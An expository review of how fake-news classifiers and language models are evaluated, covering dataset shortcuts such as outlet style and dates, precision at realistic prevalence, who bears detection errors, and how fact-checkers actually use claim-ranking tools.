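Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on real data in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*. They used NELA, a large collection of articles taken directly from news outlets' websites, in which each article is labelled with its outlet's rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50 per cent, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on titles and text. It was 96.9 per cent accurate with a random split, but averaged 80.4 per cent when no outlet appeared in both training and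 test data.

That average covers five ways of dividing the outlets, and the results ranged from below 60 per cent to above 90. The model did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect results near the lower end for newly launched unreliable sites, which may not resemble any outlet in the training data.

In a second experiment they shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything, and went back to a random split. A model could now succeed only by recognising each outlet and remembering its label. RoBERTa scored 95.0 per cent, two points less than with the real labels. This shows only that RoBERTa can memorise outlets, but it probably relied heavily on memorising them with the real labels too, since its score fell by more than 16 points when the outlets were new.

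Even the 80.4 per cent doesn't measure how well the model detects false articles, because each article's label comes from its outlet's rating. In the researchers' example, an accurate *Daily Mail* report of a lawsuit counted as unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check gave the paper a low rating for factual reporting.

Labelling each article separately avoids that problem but can still leave others. FakeNewsNet, another popular dataset, takes its labels from fact-checking sites, including one that specialised in celebrity gossip. When Zhou and colleagues trained a simple word-based model on its titles, the words most strongly associated with unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". This model was about 78 per cent accurate, while a BERT model given the whole article reached 81 per cent. The extra text and computing therefore added only about three points.

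### A dataset with one trusted publisher

The ISOT dataset, also known as "Fake and Real News", closely resembles the Aldmere example. All 21,417 of its true articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 false ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Models regularly score above 98 per cent on it. Verma's audit, published in September 2026, examined what those scores measure.

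The dataset labels each article by subject. True articles are labeled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and false ones have one of six other labels. A model given only the subject label classified every article correctly.

Verma then removed the obvious giveaways: the subject field, the name "Reuters" and thousands of duplicate articles. "Reuters" appeared in 99.2 per cent of the true articles and almost none of the false ones, and the duplicates meant that 19.4 per cent of the articles in an ordinary test set had exact copies in the training data. This cleaning lowered the F1 of a simple word-based model only from 0.994 to 0.981. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, including "said", "video", "getty" and the days of the week, the F1 was still 0.926. Agency reporters attribute statements and date events in a standard way, while the websites embed videos and credit Getty Images.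 These habits run all through the text, so cleaning the data doesn't remove them.

For a harder test, Verma trained models on Reuters' political news and false articles with three of the subject labels, then tested them on Reuters' world news and false articles with the other three labels. Another test used earlier articles for training and later ones for testing. These are the results for the best of four simple models.

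| Test set | Share of false articles | F1 | F1 with the original mix | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| New topics | 12% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Later dates | 11% | – | 0.991 | 0.996 |

F1 fell on new topics mostly because false articles were rarer in that test set (fourth column). Average precision also depends on prevalence, although Verma treats it as immune to this effect. But the test on later dates had nearly the same share of false articles and scored 0.996, so the change of topic did lower the model's score by almost five points.

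This probably understates the problem, because the true articles in both halves came from Reuters. A model could still recognise Reuters' style, whatever the topic.

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer. It beat the simple models on the random split, with an F1 of 0.999. It did much worse on new topics, where its average precision fell by 12.9 points and its F1 with the original mix was 0.689. Its scores during training showed no sign of this problem. The more capable model had apparently learned the dataset's peculiarities more thoroughly.

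The final test used LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by PolitiFact. Given one false and one true statement, the models ranked the false one higher 54 to 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This looks like the weakest of the three tests, though Verma calls it decisive. The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles over 400, so a model that had learned valid signs of falsity in articles might still fail on the statements. Thibault and colleagues also found that more than a quarter of LIAR's statements may be impossible to assess even with a web search.

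A cleaner design keeps the outlet and style the same and changes only the facts. Xiao and Mayer (2023) did this in *SoK*, a survey of 248 papers on detecting misinformation, using a neural network that other researchers had published in 2021. They first confirmed that it was 99.5 per cent accurate on ISOT. Then they collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*, all presumed true. The network called 73 per cent of the Reuters articles and 67 per cent of the *Times* articles true. When they altered the facts in half of each set but kept the tone and house style, its accuracy was about 50 per cent for both outlets.

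Xiao and Mayer conclude that house style strongly influenced the network's answers. That seems likely, but the fall to 50 per cent is better evidence for it than their detailed error rates, which don't add up. They report that the network called every unaltered Reuters article in the mixed set false, although it had earlier called most of the same collection true.

Simple audits can catch some of these problems before anyone trains a serious model. In the common-word test that flagged the CheckThat! articles, Thibault and colleagues gave a basic classifier only a dataset's 40 most frequent words. The test also flagged ISOT, four of the other seven article datasets and six datasets of short claims. In one of these, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician was labelled false, with Donald Trump the main exception. A model trained on it would learn to label a tweet false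 because it mentions a politician.

### Testing on later articles

Classifiers can also infer the label from dates if the true and false items were collected at different times. A tweet's ID number roughly encodes when it was posted. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, two widely used rumour datasets, Thibault and colleagues found that the first three digits of that number were enough to reach an F1 above 0.80.

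An obvious remedy is to train on older articles and test on newer ones, which is closer to real use but may not make the test much harder. *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), which proposes a new detection method, splits its data this way and calls it a more practical and challenging test. In Verma's test, however, later dates made almost no difference, because the publishers and their habits stayed the same. Likewise, the first website in the Aldmere example would still be writing "BREAKING" a year later.

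Zhou and colleagues found no clear effect of time either. When they trained models on NELA articles from 2018 and tested them on each month of 2019, accuracy did not fall steadily as the gap grew. One explanation they offer is that reliable and unreliable outlets often cover the same events, so memorizing an event doesn't help a model predict the label. They warn that a longer gap, or an upheaval like COVID-19, could change the result.

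The network did far worse on Xiao and Mayer's Reuters articles than on ISOT's own, perhaps because Xiao and Mayer's date from May 2023, more than five years after the last articles in ISOT. But they were also short excerpts on a wider range of subjects, so age may not be the reason. Researchers seldom study the effect of age, and fewer than 10 per cent of the methods in the survey had been tried on current data.

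### Writing style and machine-written text

Style is the most plausible of the shortcuts, because invented stories are often sensational and people write somewhat differently when they are lying. But style seems to be a better guide to a writer's politics than to accuracy. In a 2018 experiment described in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), style separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, while a style-based fake-news classifier reached only 0.46.

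Language models weaken the signal further, since they can write true and false statements in the same style. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* with Grover, a model trained on news. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, added its answers to the articles and labelled each one true or false. A classifier fine-tuned to spot the false answers was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for always choosing the more common class. Some of that success came from the false answers tending to be longer. On short answers, accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

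The same kind of classifier was 83 per cent accurate at distinguishing Grover's answers from human ones. In another test, it detected a single sentence that a different model had added to a newspaper article 95 per cent of the time. So it could usually identify machine-written text, but not whether that text was true. When the researchers reversed two statements in articles from *The New York Times*, the classifier's accuracy was 53 per cent, little better than chance.

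They also gave the CNN task to two volunteers. The one who saw only the text had an F1 of 0.68, about the same as the classifier's 0.71. The other could look things up and reached 0.84. Two people are too few to measure the benefit of looking things up precisely, but we would expect a gap of that size if most of the information needed for the task is outside the text.

Machine authorship might have been a useful warning sign of fake news in 2019, when few journalists used language models. Now that honest writers use them too, relying on this sign can lead a classifier to label true articles as false. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors identified machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, and also misclassified true articles as false after a language model had reworded them. The paper proposes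 adding reworded true articles to the training data to reduce this bias.

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, seem to contradict this result. Their detectors had more trouble with false articles paraphrased by a language model than with those in the original human wording. Both results make sense if detectors learn from their training data whether to associate machine prose with falsity. A detector whose false training examples were mostly machine-written will treat smooth machine prose as suspicious, while one that has learned to look for lurid human writing will miss a false story that a model has rewritten in a calmer tone. Das and Dodge suggest a shift in sentiment as a possible reason for the failures. They also found that some paraphrases changed the sentiment while scoring as close matches to the original, so not every paraphrase fully preserved the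 story.

In Aldmere, then, a classifier could put a warning on an accurate *Gazette* article about the libraries after the reporter asked a language model to tidy it up. It could also fail to flag a website's invented story if the story had been rewritten in the flat tone of a news agency.

Rewording can greatly reduce detectors' performance. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, earlier researchers used language models to imitate reputable outlets and lowered the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38 per cent. Xiao and Mayer found only one study of article classifiers that tested deliberate evasion, and in that study accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 50. The CheckThat! lab ran a task in 2024 on how rewording affects five kinds of classifier, from news bias to COVID-19 misinformation, but Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues described it before it took place, so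 their paper gives no effect size.

More recent work treats style as one shortcut among several. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) also tests sentiment, topic and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Detectors did sharply worse both when tested for shortcuts that already exist in popular datasets and when new ones were added.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

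A large language model can judge a claim without training on a particular dataset, so it doesn't pick up that dataset's quirks, such as one website's frequent use of photo credits. Its scores are often lower as a result, but they better reflect its ability to detect false claims. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, where a classifier using time alone reached an F1 above 0.80, GPT-4 without web search scored 0.67 and 0.56.

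It matters a great deal whether the model answers from memory or from evidence it has looked up. The largest of these tests of memory, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), asked five models without web access to label 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages as "true", "false" or "no verdict". Fact-checkers' ratings such as "misleading" counted as false.

GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims yet scored 73 per cent, so the researchers' accuracy figures must exclude claims a model declined to judge. The table converts their results into rounded outcomes per 100 claims.

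| Model | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 25 | 17 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 32 | 10 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 26 | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34 | 30 | 37 | 53% |

Saju and colleagues present GPT-4o's refusals as a serious practical limitation, which they are for a tool that labels posts automatically. A fact-checker might still prefer GPT-4o, because it gave the fewest wrong answers by a wide margin, and when it gives no verdict she at least knows that she has to check the claim herself.

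Results varied widely by language. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 50 per cent of the Serbian claims it judged, which is what guessing between two answers would produce, and on 46 per cent of the Arabic ones. It was wrong on only 17 per cent of the German claims and 12.5 per cent of the Dutch.

GPT-4o was 73 per cent accurate on claims from before the end of its training data and 80 per cent accurate on later ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 66 to 80 per cent. A model relying on remembered facts should be less accurate on later claims. The researchers point out that a new claim may concern an old event, and that OpenAI may have updated the models after the official cutoff date. They also suspect that the models judge partly by how a claim sounds.

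The improvement after the cutoff may also reflect a change in the mix of claims. The claims up to 2020 came from an existing dataset, and most of the later ones came from a feed of published fact-checks. If the feed contained a larger share of false claims, any model that tended to answer "false" would seem to improve. A similar imbalance could explain the finding in the paper's title, that all five models did better on claims phrased as opinions than on those phrased as facts. GPT-4o scored 79 per cent on the opinion phrasing and 65 per cent on the factual phrasing. It is hard to say how much of that gap reflects the phrasing without knowing how many claims in each group were false.

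If language models judge a claim by how it sounds, they too rely on shortcuts, though ones learned from their general training rather than from one dataset. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* examines language models that wrongly reject legitimate entertainment stories, and describes style as a plausible but not yet sufficient explanation.

Thibault and colleagues found that web search had a mixed effect on GPT-4's performance, even though it gives the model evidence beyond a claim's wording. Across their 24 claim datasets, search raised GPT-4's F1 score on 14 and lowered it on ten, and the average change was a loss of less than half a point.

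Some of GPT-4's apparent errors come from the scoring, so plain accuracy makes such a system look worse than it is. Two experts read 100 of its answers that disagreed with PolitiFact's ratings, and agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, which the text given to the model did not mention. Among 100 answers that matched PolitiFact's ratings, the experts agreed that the reasoning was invalid in one. On another dataset, GPT-4 lost a point on the claim "Vietnam is a place" because it replied that Vietnam was a country.

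A system that searches for evidence can find the fact-check that supplied a claim's label. This would inflate its score on old claims without helping it judge new ones.

All these models are several generations old. Current models have more knowledge and search better, so their error rates are probably lower than any of these figures. But their knowledge still ends at the training cutoff, so without search, a model can only estimate whether a report of last Tuesday's council vote is plausible.

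### Shortcuts as a way to sort the queue

People who build these classifiers can reasonably reply that a cue can be useful without being proof. A fact-checker with 500 articles and time for ten would do well to start with those from a website that has invented stories before. Despite their criticism, Xiao and Mayer see promise in systems that find urgent cases for people to review, and note that platforms and commercial fact-checking services already combine software with human judgement. Schuster and colleagues accept that a classifier can learn to recognise a malicious author or publication, given enough examples.

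For outlets that somebody has already rated, though, a simple list is enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one to block known sources, which leaves only new and obscure outlets for the classifier. People can also read a list and dispute it, and they may well need to, because lists differ. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of news about the 2016 American election in which the apparent share of misinformation ranged from 2 to 40 per cent, depending on whose list the researchers used.

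When Zhou and colleagues took the majority verdict on each outlet's articles, a RoBERTa model that read only the titles classified 88 per cent of unfamiliar outlets correctly, compared with 69 per cent for always choosing the more common class. But accuracy was lower for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, and recently launched websites won't have many. The model that also read the full text made more of its mistakes on political stories and fewer on sport, although political stories matter more to most fact-checkers.

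These weaknesses are tolerable if the software only decides what a fact-checker reads first, because she will read the article before publishing anything about it, but they are much harder to accept if a platform attaches warnings automatically. Even a well-sorted queue puts errors in trusted papers at the bottom. The *Gazette*'s headline about the libraries would be there, and the fact-checker would probably learn of the error from a librarian instead.

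## What the scores mean in a live feed

Fact-checkers and platforms mostly deal with the articles that a classifier flags, so precision, the share of flagged articles that are actually false, matters more to them than accuracy. Precision depends on the share of all articles that are false. About half the articles in the CheckThat! 2022 English test set were false, and few real feeds have nearly that high a share. A classifier whose alerts are mostly right on a test set can therefore produce mostly wrong alerts in a feed, even if its error rates stay the same.

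### From recall to precision

Suppose a feed has N articles and a share π of them are false, so π is the prevalence. A classifier with recall r flags rπN of the false articles. It also has a false-positive rate f, the share of the other articles that it flags by mistake, which adds f(1 − π)N wrong alerts. Dividing the right alerts by all the alerts, N cancels out:

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π)).

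In an invented example, 1 per cent of 100,000 articles are false, and a classifier has 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. It finds 800 of the 1,000 false articles and wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so 14 per cent of its 5,750 alerts are correct. If 10 per cent of the articles were false, it would flag 8,000 false articles and 4,500 others, and 64 per cent of its alerts would be correct. On a test set in which half the articles were false, 94 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

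Accuracy does not show the problem. The classifier correctly labels about 87.5 per cent of articles in the half-false test set and about 95 per cent in the feed with 1 per cent prevalence, which looks like an improvement, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate in that feed.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio:

right alerts ÷ wrong alerts = (r ÷ f) × (π ÷ (1 − π)).

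Here recall (r) is 80 per cent and the false-positive rate (f) is 5 per cent, so r ÷ f is 16. At 1 per cent prevalence, there is one false article for every 99 others, so the classifier produces 16 correct alerts for every 99 wrong ones. For half its alerts to be correct, r would have to be 99 times f. If recall stayed at 80 per cent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent.

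A classifier can rank articles well and still flag many true ones. On new topics, Verma's selected model had a ROC-AUC of 0.987, meaning that it would score a random false article above a random true one nearly 99 times in 100. In that test set, 12 per cent of the articles were false, and about 30 per cent of those the model flagged were true. If 1 per cent of articles were false and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 85 per cent of those it flagged would be true.

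Even this may be optimistic, because news classifiers' error rates often don't carry over to new material. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets built by automatic detectors, treats recall and the false-positive rate as carrying over, but not precision. Yet Xiao and Mayer's network, nearly perfect on ISOT, classified 27 per cent of new Reuters articles as false. With that false-positive rate and perfect recall, fewer than 4 per cent of its alerts would be right at 1 per cent prevalence.

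The shortage of true items in training data contributes to such false alarms. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) describes a project in which about 95 per cent of the claims were misinformation, which leaves a model few true statements to learn from.

### Where to set the threshold

The next table extends the invented example to four thresholds, the scores above which the classifier flags an article.

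| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts at 1% prevalence | Right | Alerts at 10% prevalence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 20,750 | 5% | 27,500 | 35% |
| Original | 80% | 5% | 5,750 | 14% | 12,500 | 64% |
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 995 | 50% | 5,450 | 92% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.05% | 250 | 80% | 2,045 | 98% |

Moving from the original threshold to the high one removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses 500 of the 1,000 false articles instead of 200. At the very high threshold, most alerts are correct, but the classifier misses 800 of the false articles.

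Small differences in the false-positive rate matter a great deal when the target is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates how often their alerts would be right if 1 per cent of images were synthetic. One detector's alerts would be right 57 per cent of the time, but those from a combination of several detectors would be right only 13 per cent of the time, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper advises users to set thresholds from the prevalence of synthetic images in their own material, which requires measuring that prevalence first.

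### How much of a feed is false

Published estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to a quarter. The last column of this table shows how often the invented classifier would be right at each level if it kept its original threshold.

| What researchers measured | What counted as false | Prevalence | Alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of vaccine links on Facebook, early in the rollout | Flagged by fact-checkers | 0.3% | 5% |
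| The same views | From a low-credibility website | 5.1% | 46% |
| Americans' news consumption, 2016–2018 | From one of 98 websites | about 1% | 14% |
| Political news links shared on Twitter, autumn 2020 | From a fake-news source | 7.0% | 55% |
| LinkedIn posts on five topics, October 2025 | False or misleading claim | 1.0% | 14% |
| TikTok posts on the same topics | False or misleading claim | 25.0% | 84% |

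The American news figure comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), which combined data from panels that track television, desktop and mobile use. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, and fake news took up 0.15 per cent of that, or about 40 seconds. But most of the news they consumed was on television, where nobody would run an article classifier. They spent only about ten minutes a day on online news, so the same 40 seconds would be roughly 7 per cent of that.

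Allen and colleagues counted everything on the 98 websites as fake news, including accurate stories on hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart, which inflates their estimate. They also missed false stories in reliable outlets and false posts that didn't link to a website, which lowers it.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides the newest figures, covering six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers searched for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. LinkedIn had the lowest percentage and TikTok the highest, with Instagram at 8 per cent, X at 11, YouTube at 12 and Facebook at 15.

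These figures are shares of relevant posts on topics that Science Feedback chose for their high risk of misinformation, not of everything that people see. Half the search terms were either ambiguous or typical of misleading posts, such as "climate scam", and the calculation left out irrelevant posts, such as recipes and sport. If posts on these topics made up a tenth of what TikTok users watched and everything else were harmless, the prevalence in the whole feed would be 2.5 per cent. A platform that ran its classifier only on health and politics would therefore get far better alerts than one that ran it on everything.

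Changing the definition changes the figure just as much. The share on TikTok rose from 25 to 43 per cent when Science Feedback also counted abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without making a false claim. The two Facebook rows in the table differ by a factor of 17, although they cover the same 2.7 billion views.

Those Facebook figures come from a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They tested how 130 headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to estimate the effect of 13,206 links. Flagged falsehoods did more damage per view, but unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reached so many more people that their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. The most-viewed link was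 a mainstream report suggesting that a doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

The factor of 46 is extrapolated from a small set of headlines and relies on what people said they intended to do. Even if it is several times too high, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the fact-checkers' flags would have missed most of the harm. Widening the target to include misleading but accurate stories would raise the prevalence and improve the formula's result, but annotators would then have to agree on what counts as misleading.

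### A few accounts and most of the links

An average also hides how unevenly false content spreads. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election campaign. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3 per cent, posted 80 per cent of the links to fake-news sources. The average age of this group was 58. Most were not bots, and they seem to have shared so many links by persistently retweeting by hand.

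For the average panel member, 1.66 per cent of the political news available from accounts they followed came from fake-news sources. For followers of a supersharer, the figure was 4.11 per cent. The hypothetical classifier's alerts would be correct 21 per cent of the time in the first feed and 41 per cent in the second.

A platform could also review accounts instead of using a classifier. A small team could review 2,107 people by hand, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest targeting supersharers or limiting retweets. This wouldn't address a misleading headline in a mainstream paper, and the researchers can't say whether other platforms have the same pattern. But for links to known sources, it looks like a better use of effort than scoring every article.

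### Who bears the errors

When a system has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, some people may still face a higher chance of a wrong flag than others. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, distinguish between the people who post a claim, the people it is about and the people who read it. A wrong flag mainly hurts the person who posted, who loses credibility and perhaps some of their audience, but readers also lose accurate information if the platform hides the post. A missed falsehood hurts readers and the people it is about. In the paper's most extreme case, WhatsApp rumours led a mob to murder the people named in them.

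Errors of both kinds can fall more heavily on some groups, which an overall accuracy score would not show. Earlier research on hate speech found that detectors disproportionately mislabelled tweets in African American English as toxic. *Yesterday's News* (2024) reports that models had particular trouble telling reliable right-leaning articles from unreliable ones. A conservative newspaper with high standards could then be wrongly flagged more often than a liberal one, or an unreliable conservative site could go unflagged more often.

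Missed rumours are harder to notice because nobody receives an alert about them. Neumann and colleagues expect models trained on labels based on the general public's interest to miss more of the rumours that affect minorities. Suppose a false rumour spreads among the families in Aldmere's Mill Road hostel that the council is about to evict everyone. It could do them serious harm, but such a model would rank it low because few other people in town would care whether it was true.

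The losses also build up along the pipeline. Suppose two successive stages each catch 90 per cent of the harmful claims that affect a majority and 70 per cent of those that affect a minority. Together they catch 81 and 49 per cent. This hypothetical example shows why Neumann and colleagues want auditors to compare error rates between groups at every stage.

This is difficult to measure on a real platform, so Neumann and Wolczynski (2023) built a simulation for *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* The simulated users formed a large majority, a minority and a small group of experts, linked as in a real Twitter network. The simulation had two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. A model recommended claims for checking, and once simulated fact-checkers found a claim false, nobody could post or read it again. The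 researchers then measured how much each group's beliefs improved.

When fact-checkers took the claims with the highest scores overall, the majority gained 1.94 times as much as the minority. When they took the highest-scoring claims within each topic, the ratio fell to 1.32. The minority's gain rose from 0.018 to 0.022 on the researchers' scale, but the majority's fell from 0.035 to 0.029, so the total benefit fell. Drawing the training claims equally from each community helped both groups, but it helped the majority much more and raised the ratio from 1.33 to 1.86.

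Neumann and Wolczynski say that their results can rank the methods but can't predict how large the effects would be in real life. Even as a ranking, it is puzzling that the largest benefit came from having knowledgeable users label the training data, because under the paper's labelling rule those users are the least likely to mark a false claim as worth checking. The comparison between overall and topic-by-topic selection doesn't depend on who the labellers were, and a newsroom could select by topic by keeping a separate list for each one.

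### Reading a queue or acting automatically

At the original threshold, the hypothetical classifier produces about seven alerts for every false article it finds. Many newsrooms would find it worthwhile to have someone read seven articles to find one false one. But a platform that automatically downranks every flagged article reduces the audience of about six accurate articles for each false one. That makes sense only if leaving a false article alone does more than six times as much harm as downranking an accurate one.

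A model that filters material for human raters needs a different threshold from one that acts without human review. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) makes this distinction for language models in content moderation. The filter must have high recall, so that most harmful content reaches the raters, while still removing much of the harmless content. A model that acts without review must first reach a minimum precision.

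People must also review the posts a classifier flags, and this workload hardly falls when false content becomes rarer. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, calculates the share of posts to review as recall × prevalence ÷ precision. In the invented feed, this share is 5.75 per cent. Hateful tweets made up 0.16 per cent of the study's representative sample. At that prevalence, the invented classifier would still send reviewers 5.12 per cent of the feed, but they would find 128 false articles instead of 800.

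At two minutes each, 5,750 alerts would take one person about 190 hours. Reading only the 250 highest-scoring articles in a ranked list would take just over eight hours and turn up 200 false ones. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta orders its moderation queues by predicted views and severity as well, so that reviewers first see the posts likely to do the most damage.

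Reviewers also make mistakes, and may make more when the items they are looking for are rare. *The news we use*, a review of psychology experiments, cites one in which people saw either 80 per cent real headlines or 80 per cent fake ones. They were worse at spotting whichever kind was rarer. A reviewer whose list is 86 per cent false alarms might therefore miss some of the items that were flagged correctly.

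The main argument for automatic action is that it is faster than human review. Neumann and Wolczynski cite research that most engagement with misinformation usually comes within 30 hours, and a person may not reach the article in time. Downranking is also milder than removal, and a platform can reverse it, though the article won't regain the readers it lost on the first day. These arguments don't establish how much downranking reduces the spread of false content.

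Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. The estimate covers all of Meta's rules, not just those on misinformation, and implies far better precision than 14 per cent. But Meta was removing millions of items a day, and at that rate each million would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of wrong decisions rises with the number of decisions even if precision stays the same. In January 2025 the company announced that for less serious violations it would rely more on users' reports before acting.

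A platform can combine the two approaches by automatically downranking only the articles that score above a very high threshold and sending those with the next-highest scores to reviewers. In the invented feed, it would automatically downrank 250 articles, about 50 of which would not be false.

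## Whether fact-checkers use the rankings

For newsrooms, the third premise in the case for automation is that a ranked list changes which claims people check or how soon they check them. The usual evidence is a count of published fact-checks that began with a software alert, and most of these counts come from the organisations that build or run the software.

ClaimBuster's developers offered a free website, a link to the messaging service Slack and a Twitter feed of high-scoring tweets from several hundred political accounts. Even so, no fact-checkers made ClaimBuster part of their routine, according to *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2018).

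### Fifty statements a day

In January 2018 the Duke Reporters' Lab began sending ClaimBuster's results to journalists instead of waiting for them to visit. Its Tech & Check Alerts worked like this:

1. A program collected the previous day's CNN transcripts and, later, tweets from selected candidates and state parties.
2. ClaimBuster scored each statement from 0 to 1. Its users typically treat 0.7 or more as check-worthy, according to McKinney (2018), in *Tech & Check Alerts aim to ease the workload of fact-checkers*.
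3. The program emailed the highest-scoring statements to fact-checkers at *The Washington Post*, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and other national outlets.
4. A journalist who liked the look of one investigated it and published the result in the ordinary way.

The first published check concerned remarks on CNN by the former senator Rick Santorum. Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, told Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, that he had looked at the transcript himself and missed the claim. A ranking is supposed to catch claims that fact-checkers miss in this way.

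By August the alerts had led to 11 national fact-checks. Even at 25 statements every weekday, the alerts would have included more than 4,000 by then, so fewer than one in 350 became an article. These newsrooms could only publish so much, and a single good find can justify a quick read, so the low ratio isn't damning in itself. It is more worrying that seven of the checks came in the first three months and the pace then fell, even though the lab had added recipients. The midterm elections were approaching, and the editors were too busy to read the emails. FactCheck.org's director said he looked at them most closely when work was slow.

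By the midterms, each email held 50 statements, half from CNN and half from Twitter. A few stood out on a given day, but the fact-checkers had to read about 45 others to find them. PolitiFact's editor estimated that three-quarters of the material was uninteresting. Much of it was unsuitable for reasons that can't be determined from the sentence alone. Some statements came from CNN's own journalists, and others from pundits, whom FactCheck.org does not check. Kessler found the tweets too local. A system that ranked such statements at the top could still have scored well at CheckThat!, where by 2024 annotators had to judge statements by their text alone.

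In North Carolina, one of the lab's journalists read ClaimBuster's 50 top claims from the state's politicians each day, deleted the unsuitable ones and sent the rest to *The News & Observer*, a newspaper in Raleigh, with a note on why each might be worth checking. One October morning she sent two claims about proposed amendments to the state constitution, and a reporter picked both that day. Adair and colleagues conclude that this human involvement improved engagement. They may well be right, but they had only seven weeks of experience and give no count of the resulting checks, and the lab's staff also had more personal contact with the reporters. Someone still had to read 50 statements a day, but at the university instead of the newspaper.

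Adair and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the low numbers frankly, since they ran the alerts and one of them built ClaimBuster. A fact-checker interviewed by Juneja and Mitra (2022) similarly said that the alerts had helped find something to check "maybe 10 times" in a few years.

### Chequeado, Newtral and Full Fact

Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Buenos Aires, built its own tool, Chequeabot, which scans national and regional news outlets and transcripts from Argentina's Congress and government for numbers, percentages and other signs of a checkable statement. Staff review the results in their Monday editorial meeting. Chequeado told Poynter (2019) that it chose about five claims a week to check, one of which came from the bot. At that rate, Chequeabot would lead to about 50 checks a year in one newsroom, several times as many as the Duke alerts produced across several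 newsrooms.

Chequeado's managers also say that the bot saves hours of reading and finds claims from outside the capital that they would otherwise miss. But some of the claims it finds would have reached them anyway. Its top suggestion in one week of December 2018, a claim that civilians fire the shots in 99 per cent of Argentina's gun killings, had also come from a reader.

Newtral uses two programs to find claims. ClaimHunter looks for factual claims in politicians' posts on X, and Editor does the same for speeches and printed text. Both pass possible claims to the fact-checkers, who decide what to investigate. Newtral says AI has cut the time it spends detecting claims by about 72 per cent (Cuartielles, 2026, *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe*). The effect on the total time for a check depends on how much of it is spent finding the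 claim. If a check takes ten hours and finding the claim takes one, a 72 per cent cut saves 43 minutes, or 7 per cent of the total.

Full Fact AI, built by a British fact-checking charity, is the most widely used of these tools. Full Fact says that more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use it, and that it processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. The software collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media and splits it into sentences. A fine-tuned BERT model labels each claim by type so that the software can discard claims such as predictions, which nobody can check yet. The software then sorts the remaining claims by topic and looks for matches with earlier fact-checks.

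According to *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, the tools found an average of 240,437 checkable items a day in July 2025 and narrowed them to several dozen for Full Fact's staff to consider. This is a larger reduction than the article's figure of "more than 99 per cent" suggests, because 1 per cent would still be about 2,400 items. When a filter removes this much, what it discards matters as much as what it keeps, and a count of published checks can't show whether it removed a serious claim before anyone saw it.

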